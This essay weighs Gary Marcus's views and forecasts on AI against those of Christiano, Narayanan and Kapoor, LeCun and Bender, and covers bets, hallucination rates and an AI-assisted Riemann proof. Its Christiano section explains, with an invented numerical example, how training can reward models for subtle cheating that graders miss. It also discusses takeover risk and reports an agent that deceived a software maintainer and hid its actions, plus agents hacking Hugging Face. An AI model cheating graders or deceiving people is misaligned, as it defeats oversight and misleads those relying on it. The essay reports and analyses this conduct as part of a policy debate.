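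On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto, by telling the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower because governments would step in.

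He gave a shorter forecast a week later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the same year if developers did not slow down. These numbers are his personal judgement, as there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate them.

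The reasoning behind the warning starts with how companies train their models. In Toronto, Christiano and Hinton argued that training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and that a model can sometimes get a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a company trains a model to repair computer programs and gives it 1 point whenever the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. An honest repair passes with probability h. The model can also cheat, for example by rigging the program to give the answers the tests expect, and the grader catches this with probability d and gives 0 points. If the model cheats on a share p of its attempts, then

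average score = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h.

Increasing p raises the average whenever 1 − d is greater than h, so training will then push the model towards cheating, although nobody asked for that and the model needs no intent to deceive.

Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.4 points (h = 0.4) because the repairs are hard. Graders catch a crude cheat 90% of the time, so it earns 0.1 points on average, which is worse than honest work. They catch a subtle cheat only 2% of the time, so it earns 0.98. At the start, the model works honestly on 80% of attempts and uses each kind of cheat on 10%, so graders catch cheating on about 9% of all attempts. After long training, the model might use the subtle cheat every time. The cheating rate the company measures would then fall to 2%, while the actual rate rose from 20% to 100%.

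Christiano expects the problem to grow because more capable models are better at finding subtle cheats. A model that can do the job properly also has less to gain from cheating, and in the example, honest work would win if h rose above 0.98. But companies give better models harder jobs, where honest success is rarer and people find the result harder to judge. Hinton compared human supervisors to a five-year-old in charge of a tough adult. According to the summary of Patel's interview, Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current method has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

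Cheating on a test is far from taking over the world, which would also require systems that pursue aims beyond their assigned task and can defeat the people who try to switch them off. Christiano's evidence for a link is that agents have begun to treat people as obstacles. In Toronto he described a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran earlier in 2026, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude deceived the person who maintained a piece of public software and tried to hide what it had done. That supports the claim that systems trained to succeed will sometimes lie to do so. It is much weaker evidence that they would go on to seek lasting power, which Christiano's three-year forecast also depends on.

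Marcus accepts more of this argument than his reputation suggests. In his reply to Newton, he wrote that nobody was close to guaranteeing that advanced AI would be helpful, harmless and honest. He disagrees with forecasts like Christiano's about timing. In Dubai in December 2026, he said that AGI would not arrive in 2027, while Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that something stronger than AGI will arrive by late 2027.

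Marcus's and Christiano's concerns would also need different laws. Marcus's review begins when a company wants to release a product to many people, but the danger Christiano describes could arise in a laboratory before any release. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving, and a company that saw its model going wrong could no longer risk slowing down. Marcus's proposal to regulate small releases lightly would do little about this problem.

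### Narayanan and Kapoor: resilience instead of licences

Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, published their best-known essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They treat AI as a powerful tool of the same general kind as electricity or the internet. Even when a laboratory has a new ability working, somebody must turn it into products, and organizations must then change how they work. In his slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives the timing of AI's transformative effects as "Over decades".

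Their case against fearing an AI takeover rests on the same slow process. They imagine a robot told to fetch paper clips from the shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important. A system has to behave well in small matters before people trust it with large ones. A cleverer system might behave well only until it had gained power, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help catch it.

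Narayanan and Kapoor also call the risk of catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that research could show the true risk of an AI takeover is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the matter. No amount of observation, by contrast, will settle whether there will be a nuclear war. They distrust percentages like Christiano's because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events to count nor a precise model to calculate from.

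In 2025 they predicted that agents trained to maximize a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Their example was a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went in circles collecting points. The incidents of 2026 count against this prediction. In July, agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Claude agent in Christiano's example was effective enough to deceive a person.

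The argument has less force against Marcus, because most of what he fears isn't speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of the most important risks, which includes bias, lost trust, polluted information and the concentration of power, closely matches the concerns of *Taming Silicon Valley*. They disagree with him about the remedy. They say that requiring licences to build or distribute powerful AI would strengthen the few companies that could get them and leave society exposed if a dangerous model came from elsewhere. They add that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and that criminals can ignore a licensing rule. They would prefer several regulators, ideally competing with one another, to the single agency that is central to Marcus's plan.

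Their alternative is *resilience*, which means reducing the damage when something goes wrong, whoever caused it. They describe what it would involve in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). A government could pay experts to find weaknesses in the computers of schools, hospitals and power grids before hackers do. It could also make suppliers screen orders for synthetic genetic material to guard against biological weapons. These measures work whether an attacker uses an American model, a downloaded Chinese one or no AI at all. Nuclear controls worked reasonably well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no similar bottleneck, and rival states can match the best models within months.

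Kapoor and Narayanan list three signs that a government measure is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification. It acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it avoids the normal process of making laws. Marcus's plan clearly has the first feature, since a company must make its safety case in advance. It has the second when it aims to prevent misuse, but hardly when it aims to prevent accidents, because a company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice is itself responsible. It lacks the third, since he asked Congress to create the agency by law. The Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw two models better fits their description of an extraordinary measure.

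Marcus's account of Sydney is a good answer to the story of the paper-clip robot, since Microsoft did not shut the chatbot down when it misbehaved. The millions of people who adopted ChatGPT within weeks did not test it on unimportant questions first, as a careful hospital might. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is more plausible for institutions that give AI control over important decisions, which are their main subject. Marcus is worried about individuals, who can start relying on a chatbot without anyone's approval.

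By late 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more weight on AI's power. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization and placed it on a chart with two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's transformative potential and the obstacles to its effects. They place many AI executives high only on potential, since these executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They place people who want to protect existing jobs and institutions from AI high only on obstacles. Kapoor and his co-authors want to score high on both. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

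Marcus would recognize that chasm, but Kapoor and his co-authors use an example from medicine that raises a problem for his plan. They argue that if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will become the bottleneck, and the next question is how to make the trials faster. Marcus wants to bring something like those trials to AI. The two aims are compatible if his reviews are quick, but the example suggests that an agency modelled on the FDA might also have the FDA's delays.

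Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has its own weakness, because it requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to cooperate for years. They concede that the federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at such work. Marcus's agency also needs an act of Congress, so neither plan has an obvious political advantage. Both plans include measures such as transparency, better AI literacy, international cooperation and monitoring for harm after release. A government that accepted the whole case for resilience could adopt those parts of Marcus's programme and leave out the review before release.

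### LeCun: the same doubts, the opposite conclusion

LeCun agrees with Marcus about LLMs more than almost any other prominent researcher does, but agrees with him least about regulation. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reproduces a speech LeCun gave at the United Nations in mid-2026. He said that LLMs "are not very smart" and mostly store knowledge and repeat it at the right moment. He made an exception for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether a new result is right. He did not expect human-level intelligence within two or three years, and he has founded AMI Labs to build systems that understand the physical world.

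For years LeCun has argued that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave research and development alone. Under that rule, a company selling software that diagnoses cancer would need approval, but the developer of the general model inside it would not. He has recently kept to this position, and in the UN speech he compared restricting access to AI to prevent misuse with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. Both he and Marcus fear a world in which a handful of companies filter everyone's information, but Marcus wants outside inspectors, while LeCun wants freely available models that any country can adapt.

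LeCun hasn't changed his mind since the rogue agent incidents of 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he blamed incidents such as the Hugging Face hack on badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He meant this as reassurance, but it also fits Christiano's account, in which an agent does great harm by pursuing the target its developers set. LeCun and Christiano differ over whether engineers can always build a better sandbox.

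LeCun repeated his view in Seoul on 12 October, when he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development. A Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), quotes him as saying that, with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building jet aircraft. The comparison is awkward for him because aviation regulators certify each new airliner before it may carry passengers, which is close to what Marcus wants for chatbots. He also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, but this safeguard is weakest for the open models he wants to spread, because anyone who downloads one can remove it with further training.

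In his reply to Newton, Marcus listed LeCun among those who play down AI's risks. He disagrees with LeCun because he thinks weak systems do harm once enough people use them. If he is right, LeCun's low opinion of LLMs is no reason to play down their risks. LeCun's stronger argument is that rules closing off open models would give more power to the companies Marcus distrusts.

### Bender, and where the sceptics stand

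The linguist Emily Bender rejects both the industry's sales talk and talk of human extinction. Riley groups her with Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, and describes them as seeing AI as the latest technology that the powerful use to oppress others. Marcus names Bender and Birhane as fellow sceptics and worries about many of the same present harms, but they disagree about the future. Marcus signed the March 2023 letter that asked for a pause in training. Within days, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues published a response, objecting that the letter focused on imaginary powerful minds and overlooked the workers and artists whom companies were already exploiting. Marcus is also suspicious of executives who talk about extinction, but he expects AGI to arrive one day and wants a treaty in place before it does.

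The table gives each person's position on the three questions that divide them. Newton's is from December 2024.

| | How capable is AI? | Where does the danger lie? | What should government do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Useful but unreliable; AGI will come, but not soon | Faulty systems in wide use, and people who misuse them | Review products before wide release; create an agency; seek a treaty |
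| Newton | More capable than sceptics admit, and improving | Companies may succeed in building what they promise | Create a dedicated regulator; prepare for continued progress |
| Christiano | May surpass people at almost everything within a year | People lose control of systems that pursue their own goals | Be ready to slow or stop development |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Improving quickly, but weaker at open-ended work | People and organizations use AI for their own ends | Pay for resilience; require transparency; avoid licensing |
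| LeCun | Good at code and mathematics, otherwise mostly recall | A few companies control everyone's information | Regulate uses; leave research and open models free |
| Bender | Oversold, and not one coherent technology | Companies gain power over workers and the public | Make companies open and accountable |

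## How his predictions have fared against AI progress

Casey Newton's sharpest complaint was that whenever a new model passes a test, somebody like Marcus finds another one that it fails. That complaint doesn't apply to forecasts written down in advance, and Marcus published several between 2022 and 2025, with dates, tasks and sometimes money attached. These forecasts made it possible to test his central claim that LLMs can become neither reliable nor general. As of December 2026, he had badly underestimated what these systems would be able to do but had been much closer on how often they would still make things up.

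### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the science magazine Nautilus, Marcus criticized GPT-3, then the leading language model. He and Ernest Davis had given it a story about a thirsty person with a cold who accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

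OpenAI's researchers described the steady gains from scaling as a set of laws. Marcus objected that the gains were in predicting words, which is different from understanding them. He also pointed out that the "laws" were only observations and might stop holding. Deep learning, he wrote, was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited work at DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent without becoming much more truthful.

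Marcus's favourite piece of evidence was a 2021 competition in NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that builds a new dungeon every time, so players can't memorize the map. A program made of hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entries by about three to one. Marcus took this as another sign that neural networks fail outside their training range.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, now tests LLMs on a similar question. Players must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. If the wall was an inability to cope with novelty, LLMs have got past it.

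Marcus reads his own essay more narrowly. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay had been about why scaling would not lead to AGI. By February 2025 he had qualified the claim, arguing in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI (Marcus, 2025).

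The adjective matters, because no leading company now relies on size alone. Companies also reward models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, let them work at length before answering, and connect them to tools. Marcus can fairly say that he always thought such additions would be needed. But most of them are further training for the same kind of network, whereas his 2022 essay recommended joining networks to symbols because he thought learning alone would keep faltering at reasoning. The essay's title gave a misleading picture of the next four years, though the passages on truthfulness were rather more accurate.

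### The five tasks offered to Elon Musk

In the spring of 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*. Marcus defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped popularize the term, said he was happy with that definition.

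Marcus and Davis then chose five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. If AI managed at least three of them, Marcus would lose. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and other backers raised the pool to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Musk did not accept, so nobody appointed judges or agreed on a pass mark. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to manage all three, arguing that three separate programs would not be general. The condition is reasonable, though it has mattered less than it might have, since one leading model now handles text, pictures, code and mathematics.

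| Task for 2029 | Position in late 2026 | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are and what drives them | Probably close | How many slips "accurately" allows |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met for ordinary questions | Whether an occasional invented detail breaks "reliably" |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Not met | Little |
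| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language | Met for length, not for freedom from bugs | Whether anyone could show that such a program has no bugs |
| Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check | Close | What "any" covers, and whether the formal version follows the written one |

Marcus ordered the tasks from the easiest for most people to the one that needs the most expertise, but AI has not progressed in that order. Formalizing proofs is among the tasks closest to completion, though few people can do it at all, and the furthest is cooking in a stranger's kitchen, which many teenagers can do.

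Progress on proofs has been very fast. Voss (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude*, notes that Anthropic has produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose original proof is well over a hundred pages of difficult mathematics. But this is one famous proof, and Marcus asked for arbitrary ones.

A subtler problem is that a computer-checked proof may not match the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), from a newsletter on AI in science, summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. OpenAI released both a written proof and a version in *Lean*, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written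 one. The theorem is proved either way, but a system that meets Marcus's fifth task has to translate the written argument, and this Lean version took a different route.

Whether AI has met the coding task depends heavily on the word "reliably". A computer can confirm that a long Lean program does what it should, because the goal is an exact mathematical statement. But a shopkeeper who asks for a stock-control program has no such statement to check it against, and may not discover a bug until months later.

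Forecasters expected early on that Marcus would probably lose on these terms. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* page gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his five items before 2030, with 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. AI may already have achieved three items (the film, the novel and the proofs) if the wording is read generously, but it may have achieved none if the wording is read strictly, with no allowance for invented details. Marcus' choice of wording supports the strict reading, as does his definition of AGI, which requires human reliability.

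### The bet with Miles Brundage

At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years, agreed to bet against Marcus on AI progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus wins otherwise.

Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking, because Brundage follows robotics less closely, and kept versions of the other four tasks. The film and the novel must now be new to the system, and it may not read reviews. They added writing obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations, writing legal briefs that invent no cases, and learning almost any new video game within hours. The last three additions, which are much harder, are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries,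 all with little or no human involvement. A panel of judges has wide discretion, and may allow about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task.

Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91% (20,000 / 22,000). Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, with the winner choosing the charity. They warned readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

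Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, so the bet favors Marcus more than the offer to Musk did. If judges decide that the books and the screenplays fall short, AI must pass all eight of the others. If each of those had a 90% chance, independently of the rest, the chance of passing all eight would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The real chances are not independent, since a better model helps with everything, but the calculation shows why Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning this bet while expecting him to lose on the Musk terms.

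Several tasks are also stricter than they look. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Davis agreed to limit the proof task to papers that rest on results already in formal libraries, or within reach of them. The system must convert all 20 papers, so one that succeeds 95% of the time on each paper would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Marcus thus built reliability into the pass mark, as his argument requires.

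With a year to go, the outcome is much more open than it was when they signed. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 bear directly on the video-game task. The judges will have to decide whether the mathematical discoveries of 2026 count as Nobel-calibre science, and how much human help to allow. The legal-brief task may be easy, because a system can look up each case it cites in a database before submitting the brief. If so, Marcus would probably lose that point but argue that the use of a database proved his theory.

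One of Marcus's shorter-range forecasts has held up better. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*, he offered to bet against Musk's guess that AI would soon be smarter than any single human, but Musk did not accept. The review *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's forecast mostly false, though it adds that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to evaluate. The review also records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten Brundage tasks by the end of 2025.

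### The verdict on GPT-5

Marcus looked most convincing in the late summer of 2025. OpenAI released the long-awaited GPT-5 that August, and in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* the computer scientist Cal Newport described a mood in which the new model seemed a little better in some uses, worse in others, and "just fine" overall. On 3 September the *New York Times* published Marcus's essay *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking* (2025).

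"It now seems I was right," he wrote there about the wall. He wrote that Grok 4, from Musk's company, had a hundred times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better. Meta's very large Llama 4 had also disappointed people, and in his view GPT-5 showed "decisively" that scaling had lost steam. He described LLMs as souped-up machines for statistical regurgitation that would keep having trouble with truth, hallucination and reasoning. AGI by 2027 now seemed remote to him. He repeated his earlier proposals for research and thought neurosymbolic systems might overtake pure scaling by the end of the decade.

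The word "decisively" now looks wrong. Three disappointing releases are weak evidence of a trend, and the improvement he thought had ended continued over the following fifteen months. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series, the best OpenAI model of May 2025 scored 3%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

Marcus's charge of "regurgitation" has held up less well. A few months before the essay, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper that people can't stop talking about*, he wrote that the models are great on familiar problems but "on anything else they are suspect". He quoted a software engineer who called them decent solvers of already solved problems. He had some evidence for this in 2025, because he and Davis had seen performance collapse on contest problems when researchers tested models within hours of the contest, before the answers could spread. But in 2026 models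 solved hundreds of problems that no one had ever solved, so they could not have been repeating existing proofs.

The trouble with truth did continue. By 13 November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) acknowledged that one could argue reliability was improving, but replied that it might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies were investing. This claim is weaker than the one in *Taming Silicon Valley* because it concerns the return on investment and could be true even if the technology eventually becomes dependable.

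### High scores and false answers

GPT-6.2 Astra got two different scores on ARC-AGI-3 because the test setup, the software that passes information between the model and the game, was different. The model solved everything with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but earned a little over 70% of the points with the standard one. The higher score better shows what the model can do when experts prepare the setup. The lower score, and the gap between the two, matter more to a hospital or small firm that connects the model to its own software.

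The figures for false answers vary far more. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. It calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined).

The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. In the firm's tests in autumn 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon.

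A model with a high rate can still know more than one with a low rate, and most of its answers can still be true. In a made-up example, two models each face 1,000 questions. The first answers 600 correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the other 400, or 236. The second answers 400 correctly and gives false answers to 4% of the other 600, or 24. The first therefore gives 200 more right answers and 212 more false ones. A mathematician with a proof checker would choose the first model, but a patient with no way to check the answers would be safer with the second.

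Marcus attributes hallucination to the basic mechanism of LLMs. That mechanism alone can't explain why models that share it guess at quite different rates. Much of the difference must come from how companies train them after pretraining.

A scoring rule shows how this can happen. Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for saying that it doesn't know, and takes away k points for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

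p > k / (1 + k).

If wrong answers carry no penalty (k = 0), the model does best by always guessing. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (k = 1), it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, and if k is 9, only when it is at least 90% sure. Raising k can help only if the network has an internal estimate of p, the probability that its answer is right, that is better than chance. Gemini 4 Argon's result suggests that a network can have such an estimate, which Marcus's account gives no reason to expect.

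Hallucination is inherent in the sense that every model in this comparison still does it. But the rate is not fixed, and a company can lower it a great deal if it accepts more refusals. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists Marcus's forecast that in 2029 pure LLMs will still hallucinate and other designs may do better. He will very likely be right about pure LLMs. However, the forecast would be correct even if they gave only one false answer in a million, so we can infer little from it about whether people will be able to depend on the systems.

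The range in how often these models guess also supports Marcus's long-held view that greater ability would not automatically bring reliability. Gemini 4 Carbon is a stronger model than Argon but guessed nearly three times as often. Astra, which is among the strongest models of all, guessed the most of the four. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who surveys AI news every week and is much more alarmed than Marcus about what AI can do, concluded in *AI #197* (2026) that Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

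### The Riemann hypothesis

The hardest test of Marcus's views came on Friday 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and li(x) for the standard estimate of that number, the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on how far off the estimate can be:

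|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upward,

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14159. Below a trillion, for example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. The formula allows an error of about 1.1 million. Computers had checked cases like this for decades, but no amount of checking can cover every x.

Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had made an advance on a related question and that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on Metaculus had put the date in the 2040s as recently as July and at 2035 just before the announcement. One forecaster asked Claude for the odds of a proof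 over a 40-day window, and Claude answered 0.05% and warned that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. The same family of models had helped to find the proof, so Claude's misplaced confidence gives Marcus a strong example of ability without reliability.

#### How people checked it

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. A Lean proof starts with a formal statement of the theorem and builds up to it in tiny steps. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to follow the argument.

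That leaves a few ways to go wrong, and Torres describes how people ruled them out. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon each compiled the code independently. Others ran it through separately written checkers in case Lean's own kernel had a bug. Two comparison tools confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, so nobody had changed a definition to make it trivial. The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof.

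Marcus responded on 22 November with *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (2026). He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then gave reasons, of uneven quality, not to read too much into it.

#### Human guidance

Marcus mainly argued that AI did not do it alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who also understands AI, guided Claude for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, no current system would have succeeded without him. Marcus also argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed Alpöge.

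Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, partly supports this. He had combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and steered the work to the real setting that resembled it. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude made the crucial suggestion about how long a certain chain of constructions should be. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, from an announcement by OpenAI on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November, although the two had been working on other mathematics for months before.

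"Extensive human guidance" is accurate for the early stage, and "drove" is too strong for the later one. Marcus may well be right that Claude could not have managed alone, but nobody has tested this.

Other results make it hard to extend the point to mathematics in general. In October OpenAI released 377 results, most of which, as Torres notes, came from a single prompt. No expert suggested a promising setting to the model. Mowshowitz reported at the time that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results for roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

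The models failed ten times for each success, but these were open research problems, and a professional mathematician might spend years on such problems and fail as often. The October results show that models can do original mathematics without close guidance, but not that a model can do it on whichever problem someone needs solved.

Marcus's inference about AGI is also weaker than it looks, because mathematicians need collaborators too, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Claude's false answers and its inability to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen are better evidence against calling it an AGI.

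#### Length and new ideas

Marcus also called the proof "hardly elegant" because it ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge had given that figure in his announcement, but said the next day that it had been a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the real length was about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

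*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report (Jay, 2026), describes how volunteers first tried to trim the code by deleting everything the final theorem did not use. They could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled. Then Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, rewrote the code in about 76,000 lines, a cut of more than 99.5%. The original took 21 hours to check on a powerful server, and the new one takes an hour or two on an ordinary machine. Jay estimates from the 250,000-page figure that a written version might fill fewer than 1,300 pages. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310, though denser code probably needs more explanation per line.

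Marcus's remark about elegance was therefore out of date within four days. He had also mistaken a feature of the first draft for one of the method itself.

His claim that the proof had so far brought no new techniques or concepts is harder to assess. Alpöge's announcement described new ideas in some detail, and two number theorists, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, were already discussing what they might lead to. But few people understood them yet. The mathematician Terence Tao placed the proof at the least digested end of a range from arguments people can read to arguments that exist only in Lean. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Marcus and argue that something people can't understand or share is not a proof. On their definition, a 76,000-line argument could become a proof once somebody explains it, without any line changing. That seems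 an odd test of whether a theorem has been proved, though it is more sensible as a statement of what mathematicians want from proofs.

#### Mathematics as a model for other fields

Marcus's most serious reservation is that mathematics is unusual. Claude could draw on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines written over years by hundreds of people or more, and on a checker that gives a definite yes or no. Biology, business and robotics have neither. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and he was right. Kapoor and his colleagues agree with him on this and see a widening gap between checkable and open-ended work.

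The evidence is mixed on how much the library mattered. The first version of the proof was about seven times the size of Mathlib, and Jay reports that only 6.6% of it was the final argument. The rest built the tools for that argument, including whole mature theories that Mathlib lacked, so Claude was writing its own library, far larger than the human one. But the rewritten version is only about 3% as long as Mathlib, so it relies on what people had already built.

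Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for more than twenty years, argues in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the methods that work in mathematics should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better. Software, cryptography and chip design also have tests, though Marcus is right that negotiating a contract doesn't. His list of untestable fields is a reason to expect uneven progress, but it is less reassuring than he seems to think, because some of the testable fields are among the most dangerous.

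He ended by comparing the proof with the 1997 victory of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, over Garry Kasparov, which amazed everyone but changed little. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers letters. The comparison may still fit the economic effects, since, as Marcus says, a theorem about primes doesn't help anyone with a tax return.

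### Does Lean vindicate neurosymbolic AI?

Marcus also says that the proof depended on Lean, which he calls a "symbolic AI solving system". In 2022 he had argued that symbols lend themselves to formal verification, and he counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a systematic search through possible moves. By 2025 he thought that Amazon, Google DeepMind and, quietly, OpenAI were moving toward his approach. On this view, the most impressive results in AI come from combining neural networks with symbols, as he has recommended since the 1990s.

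The reply is that the network does the inventive work. Lean mostly checks proofs, and its automatic features fill in only routine steps. It had existed for more than a decade without anyone using it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge credits Claude, not Lean, with ideas. Nobody calls a human mathematician a neurosymbolic system for running an argument through Lean.

Evidence also comes from outside Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reported that only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could check, so the model wrote most of those arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in prose by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Within about eight hours, readers had used several AI models to find problems in it.

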